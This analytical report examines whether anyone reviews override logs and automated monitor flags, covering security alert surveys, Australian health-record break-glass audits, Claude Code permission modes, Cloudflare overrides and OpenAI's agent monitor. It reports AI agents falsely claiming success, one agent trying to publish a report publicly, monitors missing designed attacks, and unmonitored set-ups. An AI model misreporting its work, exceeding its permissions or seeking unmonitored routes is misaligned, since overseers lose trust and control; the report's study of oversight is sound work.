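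Giving readers different evidence may matter even more. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied readers that approve or block payments. Three models that all read the same forged invoice offer no more protection than one. At the same level of safety, a rule requiring approval from readers of at least two separate records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted approvals blocked 7.4%. The group of small language models withstood every attack in the tests only after Zanolini added a fixed-rule program that compares the fields of a payment. The shop could likewise check a release against the incident system, the code history and the payment provider's settings, none of which the release agent should be able to edit.

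### When the agent's account sways the reader

Agents often report success when they have failed, without intending to deceive. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), such reports accompanied 45–48% of failures in some customer-service tasks. Model judges were poor at spotting them, and none of the five tested scored above 0.65 with any of five sets of instructions. Small, specialised detectors gave a better signal for triage.

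The natural solution is to have the software compare the agent's account with what happened. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested a method along these lines on decisions that an agent should have disclosed to its user. On one benchmark, the method raised the share of such decisions that the model GPT-5.6 Luna detected from 64% to 76%, and lowered the share of harmless cases it wrongly flagged from 28% to 22%. On another, the method reduced false alarms only from 88% to 84%, a rate at which the software saves people very little work.

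A stricter option is to hide the agent's explanations from the automated reader. When Zanolini did this, the wrongful refusals caused by misleading notes almost disappeared. But this also hides the agent's reasons for skipping a check. A team could have the automated reader evaluate the actions first, then show the reasoning only to the person who receives the flagged case. The team would have to test whether that order works better.

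### Rare misconduct and long trails

More than half of the runs in Zhang and colleagues' test were harmful. Real agents presumably misbehave far less often, so false alarms would far outnumber real ones even if the software performed just as well. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that misconduct is far more common in benchmarks than in any deployment, so the share of benchmark alerts that are real is a poor guide to actual use. The table applies the published detection and false-alarm rates to different levels of misconduct to show what share of alerts would be real.

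| Runs with misconduct | Zhang and colleagues, tuned rules | Zhang and colleagues, every action | *StepShield*, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 94% | 89% | 95% |
| 8.1% | 52% | 38% | 60% |
| 1% | 11% | 6.5% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

*StepShield* calls the 8.1% rate of harmful runs in its test set realistic. At that rate, about one in 12 of the shop's runs would be harmful, and the shop would surely switch the agent off.

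The better choice of reader also depends on how rare harmful runs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful. The tuned rules would find about 73 of them and raise 584 false alarms, while a full audit would find about 82 and raise 1,168. At five minutes an alert, people would spend 49 more hours reviewing the full audit's alerts to find nine more harmful runs. Not counting the extra tokens, that is worthwhile only if missing a harmful run is worse for the team than losing five or six hours of work.

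The tuned rules and the full audit might each flag more trails than people can read. The misuse benchmark paper describes a protocol by Greenblatt and colleagues in which reviewers could review only 2% of trails. The tuned rules would flag about 6.6% of these runs and the full audit 12.5%, so under that limit the team would have to require stronger evidence for each alert and accept more misses.

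False alarms are more likely on longer trails. The full audit examined about eight actions per run, and the tau-bench trails had a median of 3,600 tokens. An agent working with its permission prompts off can easily take 300 actions. If the software wrongly flags one harmless action in 200, and the errors are independent, it raises a false alarm on 4% of eight-action trails and 78% of 300-action trails. In practice false alarms cluster, so somewhat fewer runs are flagged. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports that a detector set to flag 5% of calls flagged 59% of runs, compared with the 69% that independent errors would produce.

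Long trails can also weaken detection, though only for some models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened trails from two turns to 64. Two of seven readers that had been nearly perfect on short trails were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-trail results did not predict which two. A team should test any reader with planted violations in trails as long as those its own agents produce.

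## Surveys: how many security alerts go uninvestigated

A flag from an automated reader is useful only if somebody has time to investigate it. Security operations teams, which watch an organisation's computers and accounts for signs of attack, have struggled for decades to find time to investigate their alerts. Security software vendors often survey these teams, so there are far more figures on neglected alerts than on neglected override logs.

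### From alert to closure

Security software monitors laptops, servers, accounts or network traffic and raises an alert when something matches a rule or looks unusual. For example, it might flag an administrator at the online shop signing in from a country where the shop has no staff. Other software then removes alerts that are almost certainly harmless, ranks the rest and groups those that seem related.

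Human analysts then take over. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of them. In the shop's case, a first-tier analyst would check whether the administrator is travelling. If nothing explains the sign-in, a second-tier analyst would find out what the account did and get it locked. The third tier handles forensic work and hunts for attacks that set off no alert. Finally, somebody closes the alert, ideally noting the cause and correcting the rule if it misfired.

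*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that alerts wait an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picks them up, and that a thorough investigation takes another 75 minutes. The medians are 23 and 45 minutes, so some very slow teams raise the averages.

Reading an override log is similar to investigating security alerts. Most entries are harmless, each contains little information, and the reader has to consult other records to find out what happened. But an alert only suggests that something may be wrong, while an override entry records that a person did set a check aside, so the reader only has to judge whether that was justified.

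The workloads differ too. The median organisation in Kohgadai's survey gets about 100 alerts a day, while the shop's engineers make about 100 overrides a month. But alerts have staff whose job is to read them, whereas an override log may have no assigned reader. The most common size for a security team is about ten full-time people (Crowley, 2025, *SANS SOC Survey 2025*). The surveys apply most directly to flags from an automated reader, because a flag, like an alert, is a guess.

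### What security staff reported

Prophet Security, which sells AI software that investigates alerts, commissioned the survey Kohgadai describes. It also contributed *The State of AI in SOC 2025* (2025) to The Hacker News, which gives the previous year's results. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) presents a survey by the research firm Omdia. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a survey that the Ponemon Institute ran for Crogl, which also sells AI for security teams. CIO Dive reports that survey's sample.

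Vectra AI (2026), which sells attack-detection software, surveyed 1,450 people. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports the survey's alert figures. Morning Consult's *Global Security Operations Center Study Results* (2023), published by IBM, is older but includes the exact questions asked. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveys them every year, and Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports the latest round.

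| Sponsor or publisher | Sample | What respondents estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 security leaders and practitioners | Share of alerts left uninvestigated | Mean 28%, median 22% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 282 security leaders, mostly at US organisations | Share never investigated | 40% |
| Microsoft, surveyed in 2025 | 300 security professionals at organisations with over 750 employees | Share left uninvestigated | 42% |
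| Crogl, 2026 | 649 IT and security practitioners in North America | Share investigated | 37%, leaving 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 security practitioners and leaders | Share they can deal with | Just over a third, leaving 63% |
| IBM, 2023 | 1,000 security team members in ten countries | Share of alerts they are "supposed to review" that they get to in a typical workday | 49%, leaving 51% |
| SANS, 2025 | Security staff in 57 countries | No such estimate in the report | None |
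| SANS, 2026 | 444 security staff, plus 69 leaders | No such estimate in the report | None |

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) credits the 2025 SANS survey with finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, but the survey report contains no such finding. According to the report, 42% of teams put all incoming data into one central log system, often without a plan for retrieving or managing it. In the 2026 survey, 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents their team had handled, the most common performance measure for the tenth year running. Crowley points out that an incident count shows how busy a team is but not whether it caught the right threats.

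### Why the estimates range from 22% to 63%

The survey figures differ partly because the questions were worded differently. IBM's respondents estimated how many of their own alerts they reached in a day. The remaining 51% may therefore include alerts that they investigated the next day or that a colleague took, so it doesn't measure how many alerts were never investigated.

Vectra's 63% figure is also an opinion about capacity rather than a count of uninvestigated alerts. Vectra's own account, *Why Cyber Resilience is Lagging in the AI Era* (Kimbrel, 2026), says that defenders "can only deal with" just over a third of their daily alerts. Techzine reports the rest as alerts that "remain unaddressed".

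Earlier rounds suggest that this opinion doesn't track the workload closely. In Vectra AI's *Research Reveals Growing Distrust for Threat Detection Tools* (2024), respondents said they could realistically deal with 38% of alerts. Daily alerts then fell from 3,832 to 2,992, according to Techzine, yet the share respondents said they could handle also fell, to 36%. Taken literally, these figures mean that teams' capacity dropped by about a quarter, from about 1,460 alerts a day to about 1,080. It seems more likely that people who feel overwhelmed say "about a third" whatever the volume.

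Respondents probably also disagree about what it means to investigate an alert. In Crogl's survey, an average of seven staff manage 4,330 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them. That is about 229 investigations per person, or two minutes each in an eight-hour day. Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes. Either software does most of the investigating at the organisations Crogl surveyed, or respondents count a brief look as an investigation.

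A survey can give a low or a high figure for the same group, depending on whether it averages over organisations or over alerts, because a few organisations receive most of the alerts. In an invented example, nine organisations get 100 alerts a day each and leave 20% uninvestigated, while a tenth gets 9,100 and leaves 60%. The average organisation leaves 24% uninvestigated, but 56% of all the alerts go uninvestigated. The example's median of 100 alerts a day and mean of 1,000 are close to what Prophet's respondents reported.

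All the shares in the table are people's estimates, which can depend on who is asked. In the 2026 SANS survey, 59% of security leaders said that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" that would avoid this problem. It is the number of alerts on which nobody made a decision divided by the total number of alerts, and a team could calculate it from its own records in an afternoon. For an override log, the equivalent is 100% minus review coverage.

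Finally, every sponsor with a figure in the table sells products for security teams, and a large backlog helps sell them. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) makes the same point about Prophet. Sponsors choose what to ask and which results to advertise, though their interest doesn't make the numbers false. Prophet's 2026 result is somewhat more believable because it is the lowest, and a higher one would have helped the company more.

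The drop from Prophet's 40% to 28% doesn't show that teams improved. The two samples may contain quite different organisations. Also, 40% of the 2026 respondents said they had switched off a detection rule, or might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Switching off a rule lowers the uninvestigated share without anyone investigating more alerts, just as wider standing permissions shorten an override log.

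A typical organisation leaves perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of its alerts uninvestigated, and the share may reach 60% where alert volumes are very high. The surveys can't support a more precise estimate.

### How often an ignored alert matters

Leaving an alert alone may be the right decision, so the share left uninvestigated doesn't measure harm. Prophet's survey results are more worrying on this point. In 2026, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, and 34% said this had happened at least three times in twelve months. In 2025, 61% of teams admitted ignoring alerts that later proved critical.

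Kohgadai defines a "material" alert as one that "risked" exposing customer data, taking systems down or disrupting business, so the term includes near misses. Expert Insights' headline, that many ignored alerts "Later Become Incidents", is a stronger claim.

The 60% is also a share of respondents, not of alerts. An organisation that gets 100 alerts a day and leaves 22% of them uninvestigated ignores about 8,000 a year. If 60% of such organisations find at least one material alert among those they ignored each year, and the alerts are independent, roughly one ignored alert in 9,000 is material. Investigating 9,000 alerts at 45 minutes each would take 6,750 hours, more than three people's working years. That could still be worthwhile, since Ndichu and colleagues cite an average cost of $4.88 million for a data breach, but many of the material alerts may not have led to a breach. The true rate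 could also be higher, because teams don't always find out that they ignored a material alert.

Intezer, which also sells automated investigation, analysed alert records rather than opinions. Its *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that, across more than 25 million alerts, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with alerts labelled low-severity or informational. A Hacker News article promoting the report puts the share at nearly 2% for laptops, servers and other endpoints.

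About 99% of the incidents in Intezer's data began with higher-ranked alerts, so a team that read only those would have had a chance to catch nearly all of the incidents. That is a good result for triage, though Intezer concludes that teams can no longer safely skip low-ranked alerts. The 1% of incidents that began with low-ranked alerts is also an uncertain figure, because Intezer's software reached most of the verdicts and the company gives its accuracy as 98%. At that rate, about 500,000 verdicts among 25 million alerts could be wrong, easily enough to distort such a small category.

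The Hacker News also converts the 1% into about 54 missed threats a year at an organisation with 450,000 alerts. Intezer's 1% is a share of incidents, not of alerts, so the figure of 54 would be right only if the organisation had about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year.

For 82,000 alerts in the same data, Intezer scanned the memory of the affected computers and found 2,600 active infections. The security software on those machines had already marked 51% of these infections as "mitigated". A team that counts closed alerts, or overrides marked "reviewed", may also be counting unresolved problems as resolved.

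### False alarms, and true alarms with an innocent cause

Analysts leave alerts uninvestigated partly because so many are false positives, meaning alerts about harmless events. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. Estimates of how many alerts are false positives vary as widely as estimates of how many go uninvestigated. Microsoft's respondents put the share of false positives at 46%, while Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023) reports 83%.

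*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a peer-reviewed study, helps to explain the disagreement. It surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven teams. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives. The interviews showed that people used the term both for false alarms, which report something that did not happen, and for benign triggers, which report a real event with a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert might flag a computer with an insecure version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. Most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers.

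The study can't establish how common either kind is, despite the number in its title, because the sample was small and the researchers recruited people through senior managers, mainly at security companies. But the distinction matters for override logs, where nearly every harmless entry is a benign trigger. The engineer really did skip the review at 22:41, and card payments really were failing. Better detection can't remove such an entry, so the reader needs context, such as the shop's incident number, to dismiss it quickly. Alahmadi and colleagues likewise want alarms to include an explanation and details of the business, such as working hours.

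Frequent harmless alarms also make people distrust the serious ones. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool had detected the attackers' malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off.

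Some employers judge analysts on how many alerts they close, which makes careless reading more likely. Alahmadi and colleagues link this pressure to mistakes, fatigue and burnout. A team that rated the people reading its override and bypass logs by how many entries they got through would put them under the same pressure.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI that filters, ranks or explains alerts. They cite measurements at one large site, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Because so few alerts are linked to attacks, analysts suppress whole categories of them, skim by severity or rely on the tool's own score. Few of the studies tested AI with working security teams, so it is unclear how much work the software would save in practice.

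### Whether organisations monitor their agents

Surveys on monitoring AI agents have the same weaknesses. In October 2026 Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, published answers from 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns and answers for AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible. Mark Woods, a Splunk executive, commented that nobody takes responsibility for monitoring agents when the job belongs to everyone.

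These answers are more credible than most vendor statistics because respondents can know whether somebody has the job, though Splunk benefits from the finding. They are also consistent with each team assuming that another one reads the log. In another result, 85% thought it important to see when AI hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact, but only 58% said they could monitor this effectively. This is harder to interpret because "effectively" is vague, and a team that can monitor hallucinations may still never look at a bypassed check.

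Several surveys cover how security teams use AI. In the 2026 SANS survey, 79% of respondents used AI tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries, most of them leaders. Darktrace's *Chapter 3* reports that 14% let AI take some corrective actions alone and 70% required human approval. Leaders may know the approval policy better than they know how carefully people review each request, and reviewers' attention can fall sharply over many prompts.

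Prophet's survey came closest to measuring whether anyone reads an AI system's work. Among respondents who use AI to investigate alerts, 57% said a person must review every verdict before closure, 40% had senior analysts check a sample, and 5% had no formal process. Only about 100 of the 250 respondents already used AI this way, so the 57% could be off by ten percentage points even if they were a random sample. That figure also covers only what the respondents require, and a reviewer could meet the requirement by clicking "agree" on every verdict without reading it.

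Survey questions about specific practices are more informative than questions that ask people to rate their own performance. SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026) found that 73% of organisations deploy AI agents or other automation that needs credentials, such as passwords or access keys, and that 92% fail to replace the credentials of non-human accounts every 90 days. An agent given access in an emergency could therefore keep it for months. None of these surveys gives the share of agents' bypasses that somebody reviewed. A survey could measure this by asking respondents to look up their last 50 bypasses and count how many were reviewed.

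Agents are adding to the alert queue that security teams already struggle with. In Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), only about 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI. But the monthly number of AI alerts grew nearly eightfold between February and June 2026, and almost all of them were noise. An analyst who closes hundreds of harmless AI alerts may well close the first serious one too.

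## Deployed systems: how often checks are bypassed and how often anyone reviews it

Security surveys rely on estimates, but a few organisations have published actual counts of overrides.

The best figures come from health record systems. Hospitals have used break-glass access for at least twenty years, and an Australian regulator has compared clinics' beliefs about their own overrides with a central log. Companies that run AI agents have published less, and they give more detail about how often people skip checks than about whether anyone reviews the log entries afterwards.

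### Emergency access to Australian health records

My Health Record is Australia's national system of online health summaries, and about nine in ten Australians have a record. By default, any registered provider involved in a patient's care can open it. Patients can restrict access to the whole record with a code, or restrict individual documents. Staff can override these restrictions if they reasonably believe that someone faces a serious threat and that getting consent is impracticable, or that there is a serious threat to public health. The override may be a button, a checkbox or an item in a drop-down list, depending on the clinic's software.

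Each override automatically notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, so a record of it exists outside the clinic where it happened.

Australia's national audit office, ANAO, examined the My Health Record system in 2019 and found that monthly emergency uses had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, when they made up about 0.1% of all access. Part of this growth probably came from the switch to an opt-out system in early 2019, which gave most of the population a record. In 2022 there were 6,557 emergency uses, or about 546 a month, according to *My Health Record Emergency Access* (2024), a report by the country's privacy regulator, OAIC.

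ANAO found that only 8.2% of these uses involved a record on which the patient had set restrictions, which would be about 17 of the 205 uses in March 2019. In the other cases, staff declared an emergency to open a record that they could probably have opened in the normal way. ANAO concluded that providers needed more training. Software can check whether a record had restrictions, so it can list those 17 uses first for whoever reviews the log.

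The agency tried to review every emergency access by asking the provider for a written explanation, and it kept detailed records and analysis of the replies. But some providers never replied, and some replies indicated a possible breach of the law. The agency had a written procedure for monitoring emergency access but none for assessing or following up on the replies. By the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the Information Commissioner, who heads the privacy regulator.

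The Australian system recorded the overrides, the agency sent letters about all of them, and somebody read the replies that came. The process failed when somebody had to act on the suspicious cases. A dashboard that counted letters sent would still have shown 100% review coverage.

### What the clinics knew

The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, later asked general practices and pharmacies about the same overrides. It sent an online survey, which closed in August 2023, to 150 of each where the central log showed at least one emergency access in 2022. Of the 222 that answered the question about how many emergency accesses had taken place that year, 145 (65%) said none. In total, 76% gave a number that was too low, and only 37 gave the right one.

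Some of these people may have forgotten a single use from the year before, though a manager with a log could check it instead of relying on memory. The survey may also have reached the wrong person. OAIC deliberately included some organisations with high potential privacy risk, so the 65% isn't a national estimate. Even if all 50 respondents who skipped the question knew about their overrides, 145 of the 272 that took part (53%) did not.

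The way the clinics kept records explains much of this. Only 28% of respondents said that they recorded every use of emergency access, and fewer than 13% reviewed their system's access logs. More than half of those that reviewed records had no schedule for it. Most kept the records by hand. When OAIC compared these records with the central log, all but one of the respondents that claimed to record every use appeared to have missed some. An AI agent's own log can also omit some bypasses.

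Written rules were more common than the practices they described. Of the 152 respondents with a policy on emergency access, 89 had one that covered which records to keep, and almost half of those 89 kept no such records. The clinics reported this themselves, and the regulator did not ask to see any documents.

The policies may still have helped. If the 28% refers to all 272 respondents, about 76 kept records, roughly 46 with a record-keeping policy and 30 without. About half of the organisations with a policy therefore kept records, compared with a sixth of those without one. The difference may only reflect that careful organisations are more likely both to write policies and to keep records.

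More than 63% of respondents selected no reason for using emergency access that matched its legal purpose, but this group includes the 84 who said their organisation did not use it at all, so the figure does not measure misuse. Just 14 respondents (5%) gave only reasons that the law does not authorise. OAIC warns that misuse may be underreported, since organisations that don't know about an override can't know whether it was justified.

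Sixty-five respondents said that they used emergency access with the patient's consent, one of the common reasons given. Consent can make the access lawful, but the emergency function is not meant for these cases, and a patient who has forgotten the access code can reset it online or by phone. A practice manager who saw this reason every week could post the number for resetting codes on the wall, and staff would need fewer overrides.

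Even when respondents noticed misuse, they often did not report it. Sixteen had identified actual or potential misuse, which the law required them to report to both the agency and the regulator. Six said they had told the agency, and five said they had told the regulator, which could confirm only three of those five reports.

Each survey respondent received an email with feedback on its answers, which prompted some to review their past uses, including possible cases of improper access. OAIC was working with some of them and considering regulatory action over other cases. These entries had been in the central log for many months before anyone at the clinics looked into them.

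Patients can also see which organisations have opened their record, and can choose to receive a text message or email when somebody uses emergency access. They are often well placed to judge an entry, because they usually know whether they were in an emergency that day. It's unclear how many have turned the messages on, but probably few. According to ANAO, only 0.1% of records had an access code as of June 2019, and patients set that code in the same group of advanced options.

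### Hospitals where the exception became routine

One person might be able to review 205 entries a month, but staff in some hospitals override access rules so often that nobody could review the cases one by one. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined logs from a hospital whose patient record system relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used these too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. The log was huge, and many of the stated reasons were ready-made or uninformative, so Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit for misuse.

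They did find the informative reasons useful, because these showed what staff needed and could help the hospital provide it without an exception. On this view, the log is more useful for repairing the access rules than for catching offenders. If the same ward overrides the same rule every day for the same good reason, the hospital should change the rule, and the remaining overrides may then be few enough to read.

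Norwegian health workers call this kind of access self-authorisation. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) explain that somebody must check it for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach. Writing fifteen years after the earlier study, they add that the volume of data makes manual checks hard. They tested several kinds of machine learning, and in the best case nearly every access the software flagged was malicious. But the logs were simulated, so the researchers had decided in advance what misuse looked like.

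Portuguese law allows only a defined group of health professionals to see patients' genetic information. From May 2009, staff outside that group at the São João hospital in Porto saw a warning when they tried to open a genetic report. The warning explained the law and the possible consequences, and staff had to give a reason to continue. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) compared the log before and after this change.

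| | November 2007 to April 2009, no warning | May 2009 to December 2012, warning and reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by staff outside the group | 842 | 5,608 |
| Attempts that ended with the report open | 842 | 3,071 (55%) |
| Accesses by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Share of all accesses made from outside the group | 84% | 84% |

In 45% of attempts, the person gave up after the warning. Of those who gave up, 93% closed the browser instead of clicking the button to decline. Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether they thought closing the window would leave no record of the attempt. The 45% figure suggests that a warning can change behaviour even where people seldom read the log, though some may have closed the window by mistake and tried again.

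The last row, calculated from the published counts, is less encouraging because five in six accesses came from outside the authorised group both before and after the change. The number of reports nearly tripled and attempts rose sharply, so the hospital may have prevented many needless accesses, but breaking the glass was still the normal way to open a genetic report.

The reasons staff gave were often too routine to help anyone reading the log. About two-thirds of the time, they picked one of two ready-made reasons, one of which was urgency. The three people who overrode the rule most often each repeated one reason. One chose "urgency" for 134 of 137 accesses, another said all 131 times that they belonged or should belong to the authorised group, and the third typed 124 times that they had asked for the patient's exam.

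Reviewers who read these entries one at a time will learn little from the hundredth. If they sorted the entries by person, they could resolve all 131 of the second user's entries by asking whether that user should be in the group. If so, the hospital can add the user, and if not, it can tell them to stop.

It isn't clear that anybody reviewed the override logs. Ferreira and colleagues write that hospitals rarely use such logs for regular auditing unless they need to investigate a serious breach. They recommend asking the responsible staff whether anyone checks the justifications for overrides and, if so, who does it, when and how.

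### How developers set aside Claude Code's checks

The most detailed figures on AI agents come from Anthropic's announcement of the change to automatic mode, which included data on how people use its coding agent. Users have several ways to control the agent before it runs a command.

| Setting | What happens before a command runs | Published usage |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | A permission prompt asks the user | Users approve 97% of prompts |
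| Allow rule | A matching command runs without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users have written one for shell commands |
| Bypass mode | The command runs without a prompt | 25% of interactive sessions start this way |
| Automatic mode | A second model allows or blocks the action | Share of sessions not given |

Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with how users respond to plans, which the agent can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans. But developers often reject a plan just because they want a different one, and they have far fewer plans than commands to read. The comparison still suggests that people engage more with one question about the whole task than with dozens about its parts. A log reader might likewise learn more from a task's goal and outcome than from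 300 separate commands.

An allow rule is an override that stays in force after someone makes it. About 5% of users allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule looks narrower but permits almost everything, because a Python program can delete or upload files. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half have in effect switched off the check on commands. If they are shares only of those with a rule, about a quarter of all active users have. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in June 2026.

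At some point, 62% of users have used bypass mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Many may have done so only once, on a project where nothing could go wrong. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode is a better measure of habit, but it may understate how many actions skip a check. Suppose a developer runs three sessions of 40 actions each with prompts on, and one session of 300 actions with prompts off. Only a quarter of the sessions are in bypass mode, but 71% of the actions are.

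Automatic mode is meant to replace both the prompts and the habit of skipping them. Anthropic describes an internal case in which the agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. In bypass mode, the agent would have published the report, and the log would only have helped someone find out later.

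The new default took effect on 14 August 2026 for individual and team plans. The developers who most need it are those who had already chosen another default. They may see a one-time offer to switch, but they keep their old setting unless they accept. In automatic mode, the software ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, so an old rule for Python no longer lets commands bypass the check.

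Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This means a person takes over in the sessions where the agent has repeatedly tried something that looked dangerous, but testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped few dangerous commands. Users may pay more attention when prompts are rare, but Anthropic hasn't published how they respond to these prompts.

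The automated check also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. These attacks were designed to get past the check, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

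### Why flagged sessions are a selected sample

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in automatic mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode.

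These rates cover only sessions that the software flagged because something in them looked wrong, so harm should be much more common among them than among the rest. If the software flagged one session in 1,000 and caught all the serious harm, then 6.3% of flagged sessions would be about six in every 100,000 sessions overall. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions the software flagged.

The comparison between the two modes is fair only if the software flags sessions equally readily in both. If the modes were equally dangerous and the software flagged every harmful session but also flagged more harmless ones in automatic mode, automatic mode would wrongly appear more dangerous.

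| | Manual approval | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6 | 6 |
| Flagged sessions | 95 | 250 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The published percentages could therefore arise without any difference in safety. For instance, automatic mode lets an agent work for longer without stopping, and a longer session gives the software more chances to raise a false alarm. The bias could also hide part of a real advantage. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, but that doesn't rule out bias, because the same uneven flagging would affect every level.

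The users differed too. In May and June, people had chosen automatic mode for themselves, and their work may have differed from that of people who approved each command. To remove both problems, Anthropic could assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of sessions from each group. Serious harm is presumably rare, so the sample would have to be large.

Automatic mode may well be safer, and the 1,053-person experiment is better evidence for that. A model did the grading, which is the more important gap for the question of who reads the records. Anthropic does not report how many flagged sessions a person read, or how long after the harm anyone read them.

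### Cloudflare's 288 overrides

At Cloudflare, up to seven specialised AI agents examine each proposed change, and a coordinating agent decides whether to approve it. Engineers can force a merge past this review by using "break glass". Cloudflare reports that they did so 288 times across 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6%, between 10 March and 9 April 2026.

Cloudflare treats its override count as a mark of quality and calls it the metric it is proudest of, since engineers who rarely override a reviewer presumably find it accurate and quick enough. That is a reasonable use of an override log, and it doesn't require anyone to read the entries. But the count doesn't show whether the 288 overrides were urgent repairs, complaints about a false alarm or ways to get a dangerous change through. Cloudflare says it tracks overrides so that hidden bugs and failures at a model provider don't take it by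 surprise, but it doesn't say whether anyone reviews each one.

The 0.6% also depends on how often the reviewer blocks a change. Cloudflare built it to favour approval, so a change with a single warning still goes through, and most engineers have nothing to override. The share of blocked changes that engineers forced through would be more informative, but Cloudflare doesn't publish the number of blocked changes. If the reviewer had blocked 3,000 merge requests and all the overrides concerned those, engineers would have overridden nearly 10% of the blocks.

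Engineers can also set a finding aside by replying to it. If a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the AI reviewer treats the finding as resolved. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinating agent reads the argument and either accepts it or argues back. Many of these replies will be sensible, because automated reviewers make mistakes. But a reply that dismisses a serious finding has the same effect as an override, and the 288 don't appear to include such replies. A team that tracked only its break-glass count could see that count fall while engineers dismissed more findings.

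The count might also be slightly low because Cloudflare designed its tracking software never to hold up an engineer's work. The software stops trying to send a record after two seconds, and discards some waiting records if more than 50 pile up. Losing a few records hardly matters for measuring performance, but a team that wants to review every override needs software that keeps trying until it has stored each record.

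### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI has gone furthest in using software to review what agents did. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system it uses for coding agents inside the company. After a session ends, a model reads the full record of the agent's actions, including its written reasoning. That model was GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI published its account in March. It checks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with company rules, assigns a category and severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

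In five months the system examined tens of millions of trails. About 1,000 produced moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that schemes coherently. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one trail in 20,000 produced such an alert.

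This doesn't measure how often checks are bypassed, because an agent can misbehave without skipping a check, and a developer can legitimately turn one off without triggering an alert. The number of less severe flags isn't public, so it's also unclear how much the software flagged that no person saw.

Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic goes unmonitored, mainly in unusual or local set-ups. Even so, 0.1% of 20 million trails would be 20,000, twenty times the number of moderate alerts. A developer who wanted to avoid the monitor would presumably work in one of these set-ups, so those trails may deserve disproportionate attention.

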